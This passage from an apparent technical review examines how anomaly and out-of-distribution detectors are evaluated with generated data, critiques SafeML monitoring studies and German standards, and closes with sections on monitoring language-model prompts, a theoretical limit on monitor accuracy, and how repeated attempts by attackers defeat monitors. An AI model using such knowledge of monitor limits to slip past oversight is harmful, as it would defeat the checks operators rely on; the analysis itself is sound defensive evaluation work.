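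The local and dependency outliers are useful for a different purpose, which is choosing a method when an engineer expects a particular type of fault. For example, a fault may break the relationship between two sensors while each reading stays in its usual range. An engineer who went by average performance on real benchmarks would choose Isolation Forest, which would probably miss that fault. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites an earlier comparison that also found that different methods did best on different types of anomaly, though in that comparison nearest neighbours did best on local anomalies.

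Steinbuss and Böhm admit that their three outlier types are only a few of infinitely many possible ones. For instance, their dependency outliers have no relationship between features at all, whereas a real fault might replace one relationship with another. They also warn that a detector that fits a copula would have an unfair advantage on data generated from one.

### Harder images, same order

Researchers can't write down the distribution of real images and change one parameter. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) instead trained neural networks to generate two kinds of unfamiliar image from a classifier's training set. Near-OOD images look like the training images but belong to none of the classes, while shifted images look different but keep their class.

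For near-OOD images they used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. They added two terms to the quantity that the generator tries to minimise:

generator loss + λₚ × visual difference − λₛ × disagreement

The visual difference compares how a standard image network responds to the generated image and to a training image. The disagreement comes from several classifiers trained on the same data. If H is the entropy of a prediction, which is zero for a certain answer and highest when all classes are equally likely, then

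disagreement = H(average prediction) − average H(each prediction)

If one classifier assigns a 100% probability to an image showing a cat and another assigns a 100% probability to it showing a dog, their disagreement is 0.69. If both assign 50% to each animal, their disagreement is zero because their predictions match, even though the image is ambiguous. For ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues kept images with a disagreement between 0.4 and 0.8. Lower values suggested that an image belonged to a familiar class, and higher values suggested that it was unlike anything in the training data.

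The resulting pictures contain patches of real objects in the wrong order. Mukhoti and colleagues compared them with four existing OOD collections. The table gives AUROCs for five detectors, averaged over four vision transformers, a strong type of image network at the time.

| Detector | ImageNet-O | Species | OpenImage-O | Texture | Generated near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
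| Entropy | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Largest output | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Energy | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The generated images are harder than three of the four collections but easier than Species, which contains photographs of plants and animals. The detectors rank in the same order in every column and within each of the six networks tested. For the two older convolutional networks, the tests also included a Mahalanobis detector, which always came last.

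These two findings are compatible because a harder test lowers all the scores, and the order changes only if some detectors' scores fall much more than others'. The choice of detectors explains much of the agreement, which contrasts with the many reversals in the previous section's comparisons. Four of the five detectors calculate their score from the outputs of a single network, and the fifth averages the outputs of several. The four existing collections also all rank the detectors in the same order. A stricter test would include detectors whose rankings are known to change from one collection to another.

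The method might also favour the ensemble, because Mukhoti and colleagues chose images on which classifiers disagreed, and an ensemble detector responds to such disagreement. But the ensemble leads the energy score by 0.04 on the generated images and by 0.02 to 0.06 on the existing collections, so the effect cannot be large.

To make the shifted images, they trained a network to change a picture's appearance as much as possible while several classifiers still agreed on its class. They then measured calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Averaged over the four transformers, this error rose from about 3% on ordinary ImageNet photographs to 25% on the shifted images. The order of the transformers was the same on both sets, so the shifted images were not needed to find it.

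The size of the increase is also hard to interpret. The training rewards images on which classifiers agree, even if they agree on the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues used a separate group of classifiers to check that most images kept their class. But when classifiers assign an image to a different class from the original, this check cannot distinguish a classifier's mistake from an image that no longer shows the original object.

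Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that a developer might not need any OOD images to evaluate a detector. They acknowledge that this assumes the usual benchmarks reflect real-world performance. Their experiments show only that results on the generated images agree with results on those benchmarks.

### Does generated data need to look real?

Researchers often judge generated images by how closely they resemble real ones. In *ASBench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether that resemblance matters for finding defects in manufactured goods. They used 12 methods to add artificial defects to photographs of defect-free products, trained four detectors on the resulting images, and tested the detectors on real defects from five datasets.

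Artificial defects helped a great deal. On MVTec AD, the most widely used of the datasets, the detectors' AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.80 without them, and most methods raised it above 0.9. The next table shows, for a selection of methods, the best AUROC with any of the four detectors, averaged over the five datasets.

| Method | Artificial defect | Learns from real defects | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
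| DRAEM | random blotches filled with unrelated textures | no | 0.961 |
| AnomalyDiffusion | images from a diffusion model | yes | 0.954 |
| Fractal | fractal patterns | no | 0.947 |
| RealNet | images from a diffusion model | yes | 0.925 |
| DFMGAN | images from a GAN | yes | 0.855 |
| CutOut | blacked-out patches | no | 0.844 |

DRAEM's blotches look nothing like scratches or dents, but their shapes and textures vary widely. Zhang and colleagues attribute DRAEM's success to this variety, which keeps a detector from learning only one kind of defect. They suspect that DFMGAN does worse because its images repeat the features of the few real defects it learned from. Realism still helped on some products. AnomalyDiffusion was the best of all 12 methods on magnetic tiles and painted metal parts, where fine detail matters.

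They also calculated the correlation between six standard measures of image quality and the detectors' AUROC. They conclude that there is no correlation, which is stronger than their data allow. With 12 methods, a correlation has to exceed 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily miss a moderate one. Two of the measures deserve a closer look:

- Inception Score, which rewards images that are varied and easy to recognise, had correlations of 0.60, 0.69 and 0.53 with AUROC on three datasets and near zero on the other two. The published p-value for the 0.69 is 0.88, but this appears to be a copying error, since the whole column repeats the values for another dataset. With 12 methods, the correct figure is about 0.01.
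- Kernel Inception Distance measures how far the generated images are from real defects as a group. Its correlation with AUROC was negative on all five datasets, with an average of −0.31, so methods closer to the real defects may do slightly better.

Of the 30 correlations, one or two would pass the 5% level by chance. The results are enough to reject using image quality to choose between generators, but they don't rule out a small benefit from realism.

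These experiments are about training data. Zhang and colleagues tested their detectors only on real defects, so the results do not show whether realistic defects are better for testing. The natural criterion for test data is whether detectors get the same scores on it as on real examples, or at least rank in the same order. By that criterion, the crude global outliers of Steinbuss and Böhm did better than their more refined ones.

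### Training a detector and grading one

Steinbuß (2020), who also co-wrote the benchmark with Böhm, tested the two uses side by side in a doctoral thesis, *Calibration and Evaluation of Outlier Detection with Generated Data*. Steinbuß trained classifiers to separate real normal points from outliers made by each of 11 generators, then tested every classifier on outliers from all 11 generators and on real outliers, using 16 datasets. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true labels, so 0 is no better than guessing.

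| Outliers | Average score when used for training | Average score when used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from a Gaussian fitted to the normal points | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Each feature sampled independently | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Spread evenly over a box | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Placed far out in the tails | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Normal points with a little noise added | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Real outliers | | 0.21 |

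A high score in the last column means the outliers are easy to find. Outliers in the far tails are the easiest, so a classifier learns little from them about where normal data end. Steinbuß observes that the generators' ranking for training is partly the reverse of their ranking for testing. The rank correlation is only about −0.3 across all 11 generators, but it is −0.7 without the generator that adds a little noise. That generator's outliers are so close to normal points that they are bad for both training and testing.

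The training column calls for some caution because its averages weight real and generated test outliers equally. A generator could therefore rank highly by preparing classifiers for generated outliers.

In the testing column, the classifiers average 0.65 on outliers from a box but 0.21 on real outliers, so a developer who tested only with the box would greatly overestimate their performance. Sampling each feature independently gives an average of 0.20, almost the same as real outliers. These are essentially the dependency outliers from Steinbuss and Böhm's experiment, where ranking the detectors on them gave quite a different order from real data, while the box gave roughly the right order. The two experiments used different detectors, so the comparison is indirect. It suggests that matching the difficulty of real outliers does not guarantee the right ranking, and that a generator can be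 far too easy even if it ranks detectors correctly.

### Text written by a language model

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used the language model Llama 3 70B to write unfamiliar examples for training detectors that also classify text as harmful or harmless. The familiar data were public comments from news websites in one set of tests, and questions and answers about unethical behaviour in another.

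They compared a detector trained on the generated examples with one trained on real examples from the same source as the test data, which they call the ideal case. They also tested methods that used no unfamiliar examples and relied on scores such as confidence and energy. The table shows FPR95, the share of unfamiliar texts that a detector wrongly accepts. The last column gives the best of four scores.

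| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Trained on real examples | Trained on generated examples | Best score without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | Maths problems | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| News comments | Programming problems | 0% | 0% | 80.8% |
| News comments | Film reviews | 0.1% | 10.2% | 61.9% |
| News comments | Toxic and harmless statements about minorities | 4.8% | 12.7% | 83.8% |
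| Unethical behaviour | Maths problems | 0.2% | 0% | 24.5% |
| Unethical behaviour | Programming problems | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Unethical behaviour | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 22.0% | 55.8% | 89.7% |
| Unethical behaviour | Discrimination and hate speech | 50.6% | 66.4% | 91.7% |

For maths and programming, generated examples were as good as real ones. For the four closer kinds of text, the average error was 36% with generated examples and 19% with real ones. One comparison with real text is less direct because the statements about minorities come from ToxiGen, a dataset that other researchers generated with a language model. That row therefore tests whether one model's text prepares a detector for another model's text.

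The detector assigned 145 ToxiGen texts to one of the two familiar classes instead of flagging them as unfamiliar. In 111 cases the error would do little harm, because the detector still classified the text correctly as toxic or harmless. The more serious errors are the 25 toxic texts it classified as harmless.

The detectors trained on generated examples had a large advantage over the scores, because Abbas and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each test set. The prompt for the programming problems describes tasks that entry-level programmers can solve, covering programming fundamentals and the standard library, and closely follows the published description of the test set. An operator could rarely describe unfamiliar inputs this well in advance. In a fairer test, Abbas and colleagues trained a detector on imitations of ToxiGen and of the maths problems, then tested it on programming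 problems. It rejected all of them. But maths and programming exercises have a similar form, so this result does not show how the detector would handle a kind of text that nobody had thought to imitate.

### When one generator does both

The risk is greatest when the developer trains and grades a detector with the same generator. Suppose normal inputs have a single feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generator places outliers around 6. A linear classifier trained on this data learns to classify high values as outliers. Its AUROC is almost 1 on new outliers from the same generator, but almost 0 if the real outliers lie around −6. The distance from the mean would detect both groups, but a test with this generator would show no difference between the two detectors.

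*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports a milder version of this on real tasks. Its detector trains on some known real anomalies and on artificial ones spread evenly across the input space. The detector's scores were always high and usually perfect in validation on the kinds of anomaly it had trained on, but they could be low on unknown real anomalies.

Grading with a different generator removes the most obvious overlap, and using several generators shows how much the result depends on which one is chosen. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) goes further by searching for outliers that a given detector misses. Because this gives each detector a different set of difficult cases, the study also scores each detector on the outliers found for the others.

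A detector that ranks real inputs well can still fail if the developer uses generated outliers to set its alarm threshold. According to *FLASH* (2026), benchmarks for industrial inspection mostly set thresholds with real anomalies, which a factory does not have before it starts using the detector. In the one-feature example, a threshold halfway between the normal inputs and the generated outliers would be 3. If the real outliers lay around 2.5, with the same spread as the normal inputs, the detector would catch only 31% of them. The developer could instead choose the threshold that 95% of normal inputs fall below, which requires no outliers. That threshold would be 1.64, and the detector would catch 80% of the real outliers.

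## Do distance methods work on real safety problems?

SafeML is a good case for testing whether toy results carry over, because researchers have tried it on squares and spirals, then on network traffic, simulated cars and photographs of road signs. They also changed the features, the batch size and the source of the classifier's errors between stages, so success at one stage does not always support the claims from an earlier one.

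### Network intrusions

Aslansefat and colleagues took the first step toward real safety problems in their 2020 paper, which used CICIDS2017, a week of labelled network traffic that the Canadian Institute for Cyber Security made for research on intrusion detection. Monday's traffic is harmless and the other days include attacks. The data are much more complicated than a spiral, but they are still simulated. The institute imitated the web browsing and file transfers of typical users and ran each attack in its own block of time, such as 9:47 to 10:10 on the Wednesday morning.

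For each day, they trained and tested classifiers on a random 70% of the data, estimated accuracy on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits. On Wednesday, when the attacks tried to make a server unavailable, the Kuiper and Wasserstein distances tracked accuracy best and the Chernoff bound worst. On Thursday, when the attacks targeted websites, KS, Kuiper and Wasserstein tracked accuracy best, though their estimates varied a lot between splits.

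These three distances had finished within about a tenth of a percentage point of each other on the toy shapes, where the Bhattacharyya distance, a special case of the Chernoff bound, had come last. The toy data therefore predicted which distances would do well as a group and which would do badly, but not which would do best. KS led slightly on the shapes but was not among the top two on Wednesday, and Anderson-Darling, which had looked good on XOR, was not among the best on either day. Aslansefat and colleagues judged the traffic results from box plots, so the size of these differences is hard to judge.

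Because the splits were random, the monitor had no shift to detect, as with the toy shapes. A harder test on the same dataset would have been to train a classifier on Wednesday's attacks and run it on Thursday's, which were of different kinds.

The paper also reports a correlation between the distances and the class of Wednesday's traffic, with Wasserstein among the highest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation uses the numbers that label the six classes, and renumbering the classes would change the correlation without changing any traffic. A distance can also differ between kinds of traffic without differing between a classifier's right and wrong answers.

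Aslansefat and colleagues also compared 1,500 reference records from one class with a window of 1,500 records that moved through Wednesday's data. The average distance changed with the class, but the sixth class had too few records to make a meaningful difference, a problem that the balanced toy datasets could not show. They suggest using a smaller window.

If k of the 1,500 records in a window belong to an attack and the rest are ordinary, the true KS distance is at most k/1,500. A test at the 5% level needs a distance of about 0.05, so an attack with fewer than about 75 records in the window will usually go undetected. With a window of 50 records, ten attack records can be enough for detection. But 1,500 records fill 30 such windows, and the Bonferroni correction for 30 tests raises the number needed to about 14 out of 50. A smaller window therefore helps detect a short, concentrated attack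 but not one spread thinly over the day.

### How many inputs the monitor needs

In 2022, Farhad and colleagues tested their method for setting SafeML's batch size and alarm threshold in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They had the simulator's autopilot drive in three styles. The safe driver stayed 30% below the speed limit, obeyed every sign and kept five metres from other cars. The dangerous driver went 30% over the limit, ignored every sign and kept no distance. The moderate driver was in between. These profiles provided known classes for training classifiers, but Farhad and colleagues stress that they are not an accurate model of risk.

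For the batch size, their power analysis starts from Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. To detect a difference of that size with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, a t-test needs n samples in each group, where

n ≈ 15.7 / d²

The most demanding driving profile required 91 frames, which at these common settings corresponds to a difference of about 0.42 standard deviations. Farhad and colleagues multiplied 91 by a safety factor of 1.3 to get 118, then settled on 120. This size was also convenient because the simulator produced 30 frames per second, so each batch took four seconds.

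The calculation assumes independent samples, but consecutive frames of a drive are nearly identical. If the correlation between neighbouring frames is r and shrinks by the same factor with each additional frame of separation, n frames carry about as much information about the mean as n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. With r = 0.9, the 120 frames are equivalent to about six independent ones. The points in an XOR square are drawn independently, so a batch size that works on toy data can be far too small for video.

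A t-test also compares only means, whereas SafeML's distances respond to any change in the shape of a distribution. A later paper, *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023), replaced the t-test with repeated sampling. It drew many batches of correctly classified points and many of incorrectly classified points, and looked for the batch size at which the test accepted all the correct batches and rejected all the incorrect ones. For the driving data, that size was 140. The paper cites its similarity to the earlier figure of 120 as support for the new method, but 120 already included the safety factor. The t-test itself gave 91, so the new estimate is about 50% higher.

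### How far is too far

Farhad and colleagues set the alarm threshold from the classifier's own mistakes, which works only if wrong answers lie further from the training data than right ones. In the simulator, they did:

| Classifier | KS, correct | KS, misclassified | Anderson-Darling, correct | Anderson-Darling, misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.019 | 0.083 | 8.6 | 35.4 |
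| Random forest | 0.034 | 0.107 | 18.6 | 56.7 |
| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | 0.058 | 0.177 | 13.6 | 43.2 |

The distance for misclassified points is three to four times as large as for correctly classified points in every row. Part of this difference could be due to chance, because there were far fewer misclassified points and small samples produce larger distances. Farhad and colleagues checked this by drawing equal numbers of both, and the misclassified points were still further away. This is better evidence than the toy shapes gave, because it concerns individual right and wrong answers and not just the ranking of five classifiers.

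But the table describes the whole test set, and a monitor receives only one batch at a time. On average, 120 independent points have a KS distance of about 0.08 from a very large sample of the same distribution. That is almost the same as the 0.083 for the nearest-neighbour classifier's mistakes, so a threshold near that value could not reliably distinguish a failing batch from an ordinary one.

This may explain why, with the moderate driver, they found a threshold that separated true alarms from false ones for every distance except KS, which the 2020 paper had named the most effective overall. They searched by raising each threshold in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation.

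True and false alarms were much harder to tell apart for the dangerous driver, and results were similar in two other simulated towns. A monitor that works for moderate driving but fails for dangerous driving is of limited use as a safety device. An earlier sign of this problem came from the toy shapes, where SafeML's estimates were furthest off for the least accurate classifier.

The definitions of true and false alarms also made the task easier. A true alarm was one on a batch where the classifier got all 120 points wrong, and a false alarm was one on a batch where it got 80% right. Most dangerous batches would fall between these extremes. If the classifier gets half the points in a batch wrong, the batch's true KS distance is at most the average of the distances for right and wrong points, which is 0.051 for the nearest-neighbour classifier. A threshold set from mistakes alone is therefore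 suited to detecting total failure, but it can miss a classifier that has become no better than chance.

### Road signs

Farhad and colleagues then turned to real photographs from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, where a suitable threshold completely separated correct from incorrect classifications. Two details of the experiment limit what we can conclude from this about the toy results.

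The first is the source of the errors. The network classified 99.73% of signs correctly, which left too few mistakes to test the monitor, so the researchers removed one class of sign from its training data. Accuracy fell to 97.5%. If the network made as many ordinary mistakes as before, about nine in ten of its errors were now on the removed class. The monitor mostly had to detect an unfamiliar kind of sign, which is useful but different from detecting mistakes on familiar signs. None of the toy experiments with SafeML had included a new class.

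They also measured distances on the features in the network's last layer, not on pixels. SafeML's developers had presented it as working with any classifier because it ignores the classifier's internals. On XOR data, the monitor used the raw coordinates, neither of which was informative alone. A trained network builds informative features, so good results on those features are weak evidence of how the monitor would do on raw inputs. In the 2023 paper, Farhad and colleagues compare raw inputs with learned features and report a clearer distinction with the learned features. They state that they average the distances over all features, which means the method still cannot detect changes in correlation.

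### When the damage is of a new kind

In the same paper, they replaced the yes-or-no alarm with a continuous estimate of how often the classifier is wrong. They mixed familiar images with corrupted ones in varying proportions, recorded each batch's distance and error rate, and fitted a curve to predict error rate from distance. For most distance measures, the curve was quadratic. An operator can then set a limit on the estimated error rate to suit the situation, such as a stricter one for detecting pedestrians near a school.

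This method learns the relationship between distance and accuracy from examples, and that relationship may not hold for other kinds of damage. Farhad and colleagues fitted the curves on signs with artificial fog and frost, then tested them on the same corruptions, on frost with snow, and on two kinds of blur. They counted a rejection as false if the network was right on more than half of the batch. The table adds up the results for six distances.

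| Corruption in the test | Rejected batches | Of which false | Bad batches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and frost, as in the fitting | 72 | 27 | 9 |
| Frost and snow | 91 | 56 | 15 |
| Motion blur and defocus blur | 98 | 53 | 1 |

With new corruptions, more than half of the rejections were false, compared with just over a third before. KS changed the most, from no false rejections out of 11 with fog and frost to seven out of 14 with frost and snow. The monitor did not miss many more bad batches, so the new corruptions mainly added false rejections, which are the safer kind of error. However, the numbers are small, and all six distances were tested on the same batches.

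The thresholds from 2022 transferred much worse. Farhad and colleagues had set them using a missing class of sign, and now applied them to fog and frost. Three of the four distances missed about 100 bad batches each. Wasserstein missed none, but 353 of its 517 rejections were false. After retuning, all four missed at least 100, while the fitted curves missed between 15 and 29. The published counts do not add up to the same number of bad batches for every distance, so only large differences are meaningful, such as this one between the thresholds and the curves. The curves had an advantage, because this comparison used the corruptions they were fitted on.

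A threshold can therefore fail on the same photographs when the cause of the errors changes, which is a more serious problem for toy data than any difference in ranking. If a threshold set for a missing class of sign does not work for foggy signs, one set on a toy spiral dataset is unlikely to work on real road images.

### Photographs from real roads

Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute that helped develop SafeML, has published a demonstration on traffic signs and on finding people in everyday photographs. Its post *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* reports that every distance is larger for corrupted images than for ordinary test images, and says this validates the principle. The results show that the distances respond to blur, noise and artificial weather. But the comparison does not include the models' errors, so it cannot show whether the distances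 were large when the models failed.

Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist come closer to answering that question in *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach in training autonomous driving vehicles*, which uses real driving images. The images come from nuImages, a collection of 93,000 annotated scenes that two cars recorded in city traffic. They cut out the labelled objects and trained a network to sort them into 23 classes. For each class, they then compared the distance between training and test images with the network's accuracy. Accuracy averaged 91%, but road barriers had an accuracy of 76% and a large distance, which they attribute to the many different types of barrier in that class.

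Bergler and colleagues conclude that distance and accuracy are correlated on these data too, but they give no coefficient, and their discussion leaves the direction unclear. At one point they write that the distance is greater even where the classification is better. Class size may be a simpler explanation for any such pattern, because a class with few images will tend to have a larger distance by chance, and a network will tend to learn it less well. The test images again came from a random split, so the study involved no change of city, season or camera. Bergler and colleagues set no alarm threshold, and their program was too slow to run in a moving car.

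### SafeML inside a safety assessment

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* combines SafeML's output with other evidence in a Bayesian network, a model of variables linked by probabilities. The paper applies this to a simulated platoon of self-driving vehicles following a human-driven vehicle. The network's inputs are the speed limit that a classifier reads from a road sign, SafeML's output for that sign, the vehicle's speed, its distance from the next vehicle and the quality of its sensors. From these it calculates probabilities for six states, ranging from fully safe to a critical failure of the machine learning.

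SafeML helped when the classifier misread a speed-limit sign. Without SafeML, when the misread limit was above the vehicle's speed, "fully safe" was still the most probable state, at 42%, and the probability of a critical failure was 4%. When SafeML flagged the sign, that probability rose to 54%, and the vehicle switched to a simpler form of cruise control. These percentages depend on probabilities that the designers put into the network, and the experiments did not compare them with how often a vehicle in that state came to harm.

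Unlike on the toy shapes, SafeML judges each photograph separately here. It compares the brightness of the photograph's pixels in red, green and blue with that of the pixels in all training images of the predicted class, and flags the photograph if the p-value for any colour is 0.01 or less. Using one photograph's pixels in place of a batch turns SafeML from a shift monitor into an OOD detector.

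The change can make ordinary images look anomalous. Suppose half the training images of a sign are dark, with every pixel at 0.2, and half are bright, with every pixel at 0.8. A new dark image is ordinary, but all of its pixels are at 0.2, compared with half of those in the class, so the KS distance is 0.5 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.3. With hundreds of pixels, the p-value would be practically zero. This happens because the test checks whether the pixels look like a random sample from the whole class, and the pixels of one photograph rarely do.

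In the paper's main table, SafeML flagged eight of ten cases, including two false alarms of this kind, where the classifier had read the sign correctly. The paper describes such alarms as harmless because the vehicle only falls back to a more cautious mode, but that depends on how often they happen. Even if the test worked as intended, three independent colour tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would flag about 3% of ordinary signs. A vehicle that passes 200 signs a day would leave its normal mode about six times a day for no reason. The paper also mentions occasional misses and leaves tests on real hardware to future work.

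### A version for quantum classifiers

*Q-SafeML* adapts the method to classifiers that run on quantum computers. These classifiers output quantum states, so Q-SafeML replaces the ECDF distances with measures of the difference between quantum states. It also compares the classifier's correct predictions with its incorrect ones, rather than training data with new data, and this requires labels.

The experiments ran on simulators of quantum computers. For one classifier, the paper compares the measures with true accuracy on four small datasets, including the standard teaching sets of iris and wine measurements. The best measure, quantum relative entropy, had a correlation of 0.54 with accuracy. With four datasets, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, and the paper advises caution. The correlation is also positive, meaning that larger distances went with higher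 accuracy, which is the reverse of the pattern SafeML relies on. This makes sense only because the two groups being compared are different here. The classifier was right on just 31% of the wines, which is no better than guessing among three types. With so few correct predictions for comparison, the wine results can hardly show that the method recognises failure.

None of these SafeML studies ran the monitor in a working vehicle or network and counted the real failures it caught. The nuImages study used real photographs and real mistakes, but analyzed them afterward.

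### What the German standards contain

SafeML's developers point out that DIN SPEC 92005 cites it, but the standard gives the method less prominence than the citation might suggest. The standard, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has short clauses on monitoring during use and on OOD detection, but none of its headings mentions SafeML. Its worked example on traffic signs uses another method, the uncertainty wrapper, which estimates the chance of an error from conditions such as the weather. A summary by Fraunhofer IESE, the institute that provided the deputy chairman, also mentions uncertainty wrappers but not SafeML (*DIN SPEC 92005*, 2024).

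Temporary consortia write these specifications for DIN, Germany's standards body. A citation in one is a sign that experts consider a method relevant, but it doesn't mean that they tested it or that anyone has to use it.

A newer specification, DIN's *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (2025), lists 92 metrics, including the KS test, the Wasserstein, Mahalanobis and total variation distances, and a version of MMD computed on CLIP embeddings. It also defines cards on which a developer records each metric's inputs and outputs, which could make published distances easier to interpret. But the list also includes measures of image quality, fairness and text toxicity, so inclusion is not evidence that a metric detects failures in a particular system. The full title limits the document to "non-adversarial performance degradations", so it does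 not cover deliberate attempts to defeat the monitor.

### Distances between prompts

Language models are a harder case. The same mathematics applies, because a program can represent any prompt as a list of numbers, using either an embedding or the language model's activations as it processes the prompt. An operator can then measure the prompt's distance from a collection of earlier prompts, but what that distance means depends on which prompts are in the collection.

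Distance from ordinary prompts measures unfamiliarity. An operator who wants to find harmful prompts can instead check whether a prompt is closer to a collection of harmless prompts or to one of known harmful prompts. To compare these approaches, suppose an embedding has 100 dimensions, and harmless prompts form a round Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Harmful prompts of a known kind form a similar cloud centred two standard deviations away. Harmful prompts of a new kind are equally far away, at right angles to the first kind. Harmless prompts in a new language lie ten standard deviations away, at right angles to both. The table shows the share of each group that a detector would flag with its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms on ordinary prompts.

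| Prompts | Distance from harmless prompts | Closer to known harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, ordinary | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful, known kind | 2% | 37% |
| Harmful, new kind | 2% | 1% |
| Harmless, new language | almost 100% | 1% |

The unfamiliarity detector flags nearly every harmless prompt in the new language and almost none of the harmful prompts. It misses the harmful ones because a shift of two standard deviations is hard to distinguish from the random variation in 100 directions, as was a shift in one feature in the high-dimensional tests of MMD. The detector with harmful examples measures only one direction, so it does much better on the kind of harm in its examples but no better than chance on a new kind.

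A toy example can predict this trade-off but not its size in practice, because it cannot show where real prompts lie in a real model's embedding. SafeML's experiments used shapes, traffic and road signs, not text, so they cannot show this either. The closest evidence comes from detectors trained on generated text, which did much worse on subjects close to the familiar ones. This fits the idea that distance from familiar text is a poor guide to harm.

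An alarm that a prompt's activations are far from average has the further disadvantage of giving an operator no idea what might go wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns aircraft that land by camera, makes a similar point. It describes rules about neuron values or layer activations as uninformative from a system safety perspective. Traditional safety monitors check rules, such as a minimum height, that engineers derive from an analysis of the whole system, while monitors for machine learning look for statistical patterns associated with failure.

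### The limit for any monitor

Some failures are hard to detect however good the monitor is. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) analyses a language-model service that handles several customers at once. A leak occurs if one customer's private input affects the answer to another. The monitor sees one request and its response, and must either approve or block the response. Let P₀ be the distribution of request-response pairs without a leak and P₁ the distribution with one. The paper measures the monitor by its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks it blocks and the share of ordinary responses it approves, and proves that

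balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

where TV is the total variation distance.

The share of ordinary responses that the monitor approves is one minus the share it blocks, so balanced accuracy is ½ plus half the difference between the share of leaks it blocks and the share of ordinary responses it blocks. TV is the largest such difference over all sets of outcomes, so the monitor's difference cannot exceed TV.

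The same inequality limits what a monitor can achieve at a given false alarm rate:

share of leaks blocked ≤ false alarm rate + TV

If TV is 0.2, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% can block at most 21% of leaks. Using a more capable model as the monitor does not change this limit. A better embedding does not change it either, because turning text into numbers can lose differences between two distributions but cannot create them.

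In the toy data, two clouds of prompts whose centres are two standard deviations apart have a total variation distance of 0.68, so no monitor can have a balanced accuracy above 84%. The detector that compares a prompt with both collections reaches this limit if its threshold lies midway between the clouds. It then catches 84% of the harmful prompts of the known kind but also flags 16% of the harmless ones.

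*The Oversight Gap* separates its theorem from an older result in computer security that any single response could come from either a correct system or a leaking one, so no single response can prove a leak. A monitor can still do better than chance at telling two particular systems apart if they produce responses with different frequencies. The theorem measures how much better it can do when it sees one response at a time.

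### Has the model changed?

A distance is better suited to checking whether a provider has changed the model behind a service. The operator sends a fixed set of prompts, stores the answers, and later sends the same prompts again. A two-sample test then compares the old and new answers. Unlike a monitor for harmful prompts, this test does not have to classify individual texts, and the operator can collect as many answers as the budget allows.

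Suppose one of the prompts has a yes-or-no answer, and the original model says yes 70% of the time while the changed one says yes 60% of the time. With a kernel that is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones,

MMD² = (0.7 − 0.6)² + (0.3 − 0.4)² = 0.02

A test would need about 360 answers from each model to detect this difference with 80% power at the 5% level. Using many prompts can reduce that number, because the change may be larger on some of them.

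The distance does not show whether a provider made the model safer, made it cheaper to run, or damaged it. A model can also change only on prompts that the operator never sends. The test is mainly useful for deciding when to repeat a proper safety evaluation.

### Rare harms, repeated attempts and the cost of an alarm

Toy datasets usually contain similar numbers of familiar and unfamiliar points, but harmful prompts may be very rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful and a service receives a million prompts a day. The better detector in the example, which catches 37% of a known kind of harm with 1% false alarms, would find 37 of the 100 harmful prompts and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one alarm in 270 would be real. With 0.1% false alarms, it would flag about 1,000 harmless prompts but find only 14 of the harmful ones. AUROC would be the same in all these cases because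 it does not depend on how common harm is or where the operator sets the threshold.

People who want to misuse a system also respond to its defences. A test's power is how often it detects inputs from a fixed distribution, but the distribution changes when someone chooses inputs in order to pass. Repeated attempts help even an unskilled attacker. A monitor that catches 90% of single attempts has an 88% chance of missing at least one of 20 independent attempts. An evaluation on fixed data, whether toy or real, doesn't measure these effects, so testers have to try to defeat the monitor and should report how many attempts they needed.

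The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds. An unnecessary block may delay a customer by a few seconds, while an unnecessary handover may surprise a driver in heavy traffic. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* lists evaluating a monitor's effect on the safety of the whole system as a separate problem from designing the detector. In the prompt example, the monitor would be worth using only if stopping one harmful prompt justified about 270 false alarms. An operator might accept that if each false alarm only sends a prompt to a second, slower check, but probably not if it closes a customer's account.
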